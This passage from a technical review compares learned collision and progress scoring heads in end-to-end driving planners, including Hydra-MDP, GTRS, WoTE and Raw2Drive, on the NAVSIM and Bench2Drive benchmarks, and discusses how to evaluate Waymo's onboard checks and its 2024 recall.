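| Tuned weights added | 98.1 | 96.1 | 85.7 |
| Progress head added | 98.3 | 96.0 | 86.5 |
| One head for the overall score | 97.5 | 88.9 | 80.2 |

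The rule heads helped most with staying on the road, but they also cut the points lost to collisions from 2.8 to 1.7. Replacing the separate heads with one that predicts the overall score made the planner slightly worse than imitation alone, so separate heads scored better as well as being easier to inspect. Tuning the weights contributed 2.7 of the 5.6 points gained over imitation, but Li and colleagues do not say which data they used for the tuning. If they used the test scenes, the scores are somewhat too high. Combining three larger models raised the score to 91.0.

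### Paths outside the candidate set

A fixed set of paths cannot contain the best one for every situation, so later planners add paths that a second network generates for the scene. The heads must then score paths they never trained on. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* with GTRS, a successor to Hydra-MDP. They trained the heads on a fixed set of 16,384 paths, then used them to score 100 generated paths in the difficult scenes of the two-stage benchmark.

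| How the planner chooses | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the generated paths | 25.6 |
| Heads choose among the generated paths | 36.7 |
| Heads choose from their own training set | 39.7 |
| Heads choose from both | 40.8 |
| Heads choose from the generated paths and a smaller set of 8,192 | 42.0 |
| The same, with half the training paths dropped at random | 43.4 |

The heads generalize to new paths, since the paths they choose score 11 points higher than randomly chosen ones. This comparison tests all the heads together, so the collision head might have generalized better or worse than the rest.

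Reducing the candidate set from 16,384 to 8,192 fixed paths raised the score. Li, Yao and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation in the rendered scenes. The smaller set may also have helped because it contains fewer overrated plans, which planners tend to select.

GTRS won the 2025 challenge with a combination of six models that scored 49.4. By March 2026, the best learned planner on the public leaderboard was DrivoR, from *Driving on Registers* (2026), with 54.5. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which receives the true positions of all road users, scored 56.6. The scoring had changed slightly since the comparison with GTRS, in which PDM-Closed scored 51.3, so the GTRS and DrivoR scores are not directly comparable.

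| Planner, March 2026 | No collision, stage 1 / 2 | Progress, stage 1 / 2 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 88.8 / 83.2 | 77.5 / 71.3 | 11.4 |
| Car's own motion only | 93.2 / 77.2 | 81.2 / 77.1 | 14.1 |
| NavFormer, with Hydra-MDP's heads | 96.2 / 85.7 | 83.8 / 90.1 | 34.1 |
| SimScale | 99.5 / 94.5 | 69.6 / 75.8 | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 99.1 / 92.3 | 75.4 / 75.7 | 54.5 |

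The two highest-scoring planners in the table traded progress for safety. Even so, DrivoR's no-collision score fell from 99.1 in the recorded scenes to 92.3 in the second stage, where the car starts from a slightly different position, so at least 7.7% of its second-stage paths, counted by weight, ended in an at-fault collision. Poor image quality explains little of such drops. When Cao and colleagues gave an older planner images rendered from the original viewpoint, its score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, but with images rendered from the shifted positions it fell to 44.2.

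### Imagining the result of each path

Hydra-MDP's heads score a path from the current scene alone. WoTE, the planner in Li, Wang and colleagues' *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (2025), also uses predictions of future scenes. It encodes the current scene as a small grid seen from above and proposes 256 paths. For each path, a world model predicts the grid two and four seconds ahead. A reward model with the same types of head as Hydra-MDP then scores the path from the current and predicted grids.

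A recording shows only what happened after the human driver's path, so a world model cannot learn from it where the other 255 candidate paths would lead. WoTE's training therefore uses a simulator to generate a map of the future for each path. The whole calculation takes about 19 milliseconds.

WoTE scored 88.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 86.5 for Hydra-MDP. The ablations used a shorter training run:

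| Version of WoTE | No collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a path without scoring alternatives | 96.4 | 81.0 |
| Scores paths from the current scene | 97.1 | 83.2 |
| Scores paths from imagined futures too | 98.0 | 85.6 |
| The same, choosing by closeness to human paths only | 97.9 | 83.5 |
| The same, choosing by the simulator-trained heads only | 96.5 | 83.6 |

Predicting the future improved results about as much as scoring paths did, which is good evidence for the world model. The last row is less encouraging for the collision head, because a planner that relied only on the simulator-trained heads collided about as often as one that scored nothing. Choosing paths by closeness to human driving avoided more collisions, although that head was not trained to predict them. Abouelazm and colleagues found a similar result with cost-based planners, where a term for distance to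 the human path kept the lowest-cost candidates close to sensible driving.

WoTE also worked with candidate paths it had not trained on. Its score rose from 84.0 to 85.3 when it used 1,024 candidates instead of the 256 from training. Both sets came from clustering human-driven paths, so the new candidates were probably similar to the old ones, and this is an easier test than the one for GTRS.

The published results for Hydra-MDP, GTRS and WoTE do not include how often the collision head agrees with the simulator. Researchers could easily measure this, since the simulator can check every candidate in every test scene for collisions. The no-collision score covers only the path the planner chose. If that path crashes, the head may have failed to predict the collision, or it may have predicted it but been outweighed by the other terms in the formula. These planners also learn from the same rules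 used to score them, so a high score shows that they have learned NAVSIM's definition of safe driving, which has gaps.

### Closed-loop driving in CARLA

Bench2Drive tests planners in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles react to the car and its earlier decisions affect what it faces later. It has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation, such as a vehicle cutting in. It reports CARLA's driving score and a success rate, which is the percentage of routes the car finishes in time without a violation. The figures below come from three studies.

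| Planner | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| TCP (proposes a path without scoring alternatives) | 59.9 | 30.0% |
| WoTE, built on TCP | 61.7 | 31.4% |
| UniAD with heads that score speeds | 74.3 | 49.1% |
| ADT (generates controls directly) | 77.9 | 55.0% |

Adding WoTE's path scoring to TCP produced only three more successful routes out of 220, much less than its improvement on NAVSIM would suggest. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) had more success with heads that score candidate speeds for collisions, traffic lights and stop signs. Adding them to UniAD raised the success rate by 46.7 percentage points in emergency braking and 31.1 in overtaking, the two abilities that depend on the collision head. Gains in these two abilities suggest that the collision head detects danger.

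The same planner's success rate also depended on how it chose among the speeds that the heads rated as safe. It succeeded on 49.1% of routes when it chose the middle speed, but on only 40.5% when it chose the fastest. Some of the speeds rated as safe were probably unsafe, although faster driving can also cause failures that the heads do not cover.

ADT, the planner in *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), did even better, so a planner does not need scoring heads to do well on this benchmark. None of these results separates collisions from other failures, because a route fails whether the car hits a pedestrian, runs a stop sign or takes too long.

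### Reinforcement learning in a driving world model

Planners can also learn by trial and error inside a world model, as SafeDreamer does. *Think2Drive* (Li et al., 2024) trained such a policy to drive CARLA's difficult scenarios at expert level in three days on a single GPU. The policy's input was the exact state of the simulated traffic, information that real cars don't have.

*Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to camera images. It first trained a world model on the exact state, then trained a second one on images to match the first model's internal states. In the image-based model, the usual heads for predicting the reward and whether the episode continues did not learn properly, because the reward can change abruptly between successive images that look almost identical.

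The solution was to run both models side by side during training. The policy acts in the image-based model, the exact-state model predicts the results of the same actions, and its heads supply the reward. Both models use the same random draw at each step, because separate draws would make their predicted futures diverge.

Raw2Drive has no cost head, but a cost head would probably face the same problem in realistic traffic, because a collision signal also jumps from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical images. SafeDreamer's cost head did learn from images, but in much simpler scenes. Hydra-MDP's collision head may have an easier task because it scores four seconds at a time, and that score changes less abruptly from one image to the next.

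Yang and colleagues report better results than any imitation-based planner on Bench2Drive and on CARLA's long routes. At run time, the car follows the trained policy without scoring its actions, so it produces no predictions of harm to compare with what happens.

### What public-road driving reveals

Companies that operate cars on public roads publish much less about their predictors. Tesla and Huawei reportedly train their systems by imitating human drivers, but Yang and colleagues note that these reports are unverified because the companies have not officially disclosed the technical details.

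In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described a "critic" that reviews the fleet's driving and flags poor decisions for use as training material, and an onboard layer that checks the planner's paths. The critic reviews driving after it happens, so it does not closely resemble a cost head. The onboard layer is closer to a safety filter. To judge either, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous paths it accepts and how many harmless ones it rejects, but Waymo's description gives neither figure.

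In May 2024, an empty Waymo taxi in Phoenix drove into a utility pole beside an alley. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles, explaining that the software had given the pole too low a damage score and that the map lacked the hard edge of the road. A damage score is a kind of predicted cost, so this was a false-safe prediction in a deployed car. The recall doesn't show how often such errors occur, because there is no record of how many poles the same software had scored correctly.

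Crash statistics cover millions of miles but do not separate the parts of the system. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers and found far fewer injury crashes. That result reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps, choice of streets and onboard checks. For example, if a car's planner proposes a dangerous path every 1,000 miles, its collision head misses 10% of them, and a separate emergency brake fails to stop 10% of the paths the head misses, the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. A car with the same planner, no emergency brake and a head that misses only 1% of dangerous paths has the same crash rate, although its head misses a tenth as many.

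False alarms are even harder to find in these statistics. If a car brakes for a harmless shadow, the event is counted only if someone runs into the car, so a service whose head flags too many safe paths could still have an excellent safety record. To evaluate the head, a company would have to compare the head's logged outputs with what happened next and simulate the paths the car rejected.
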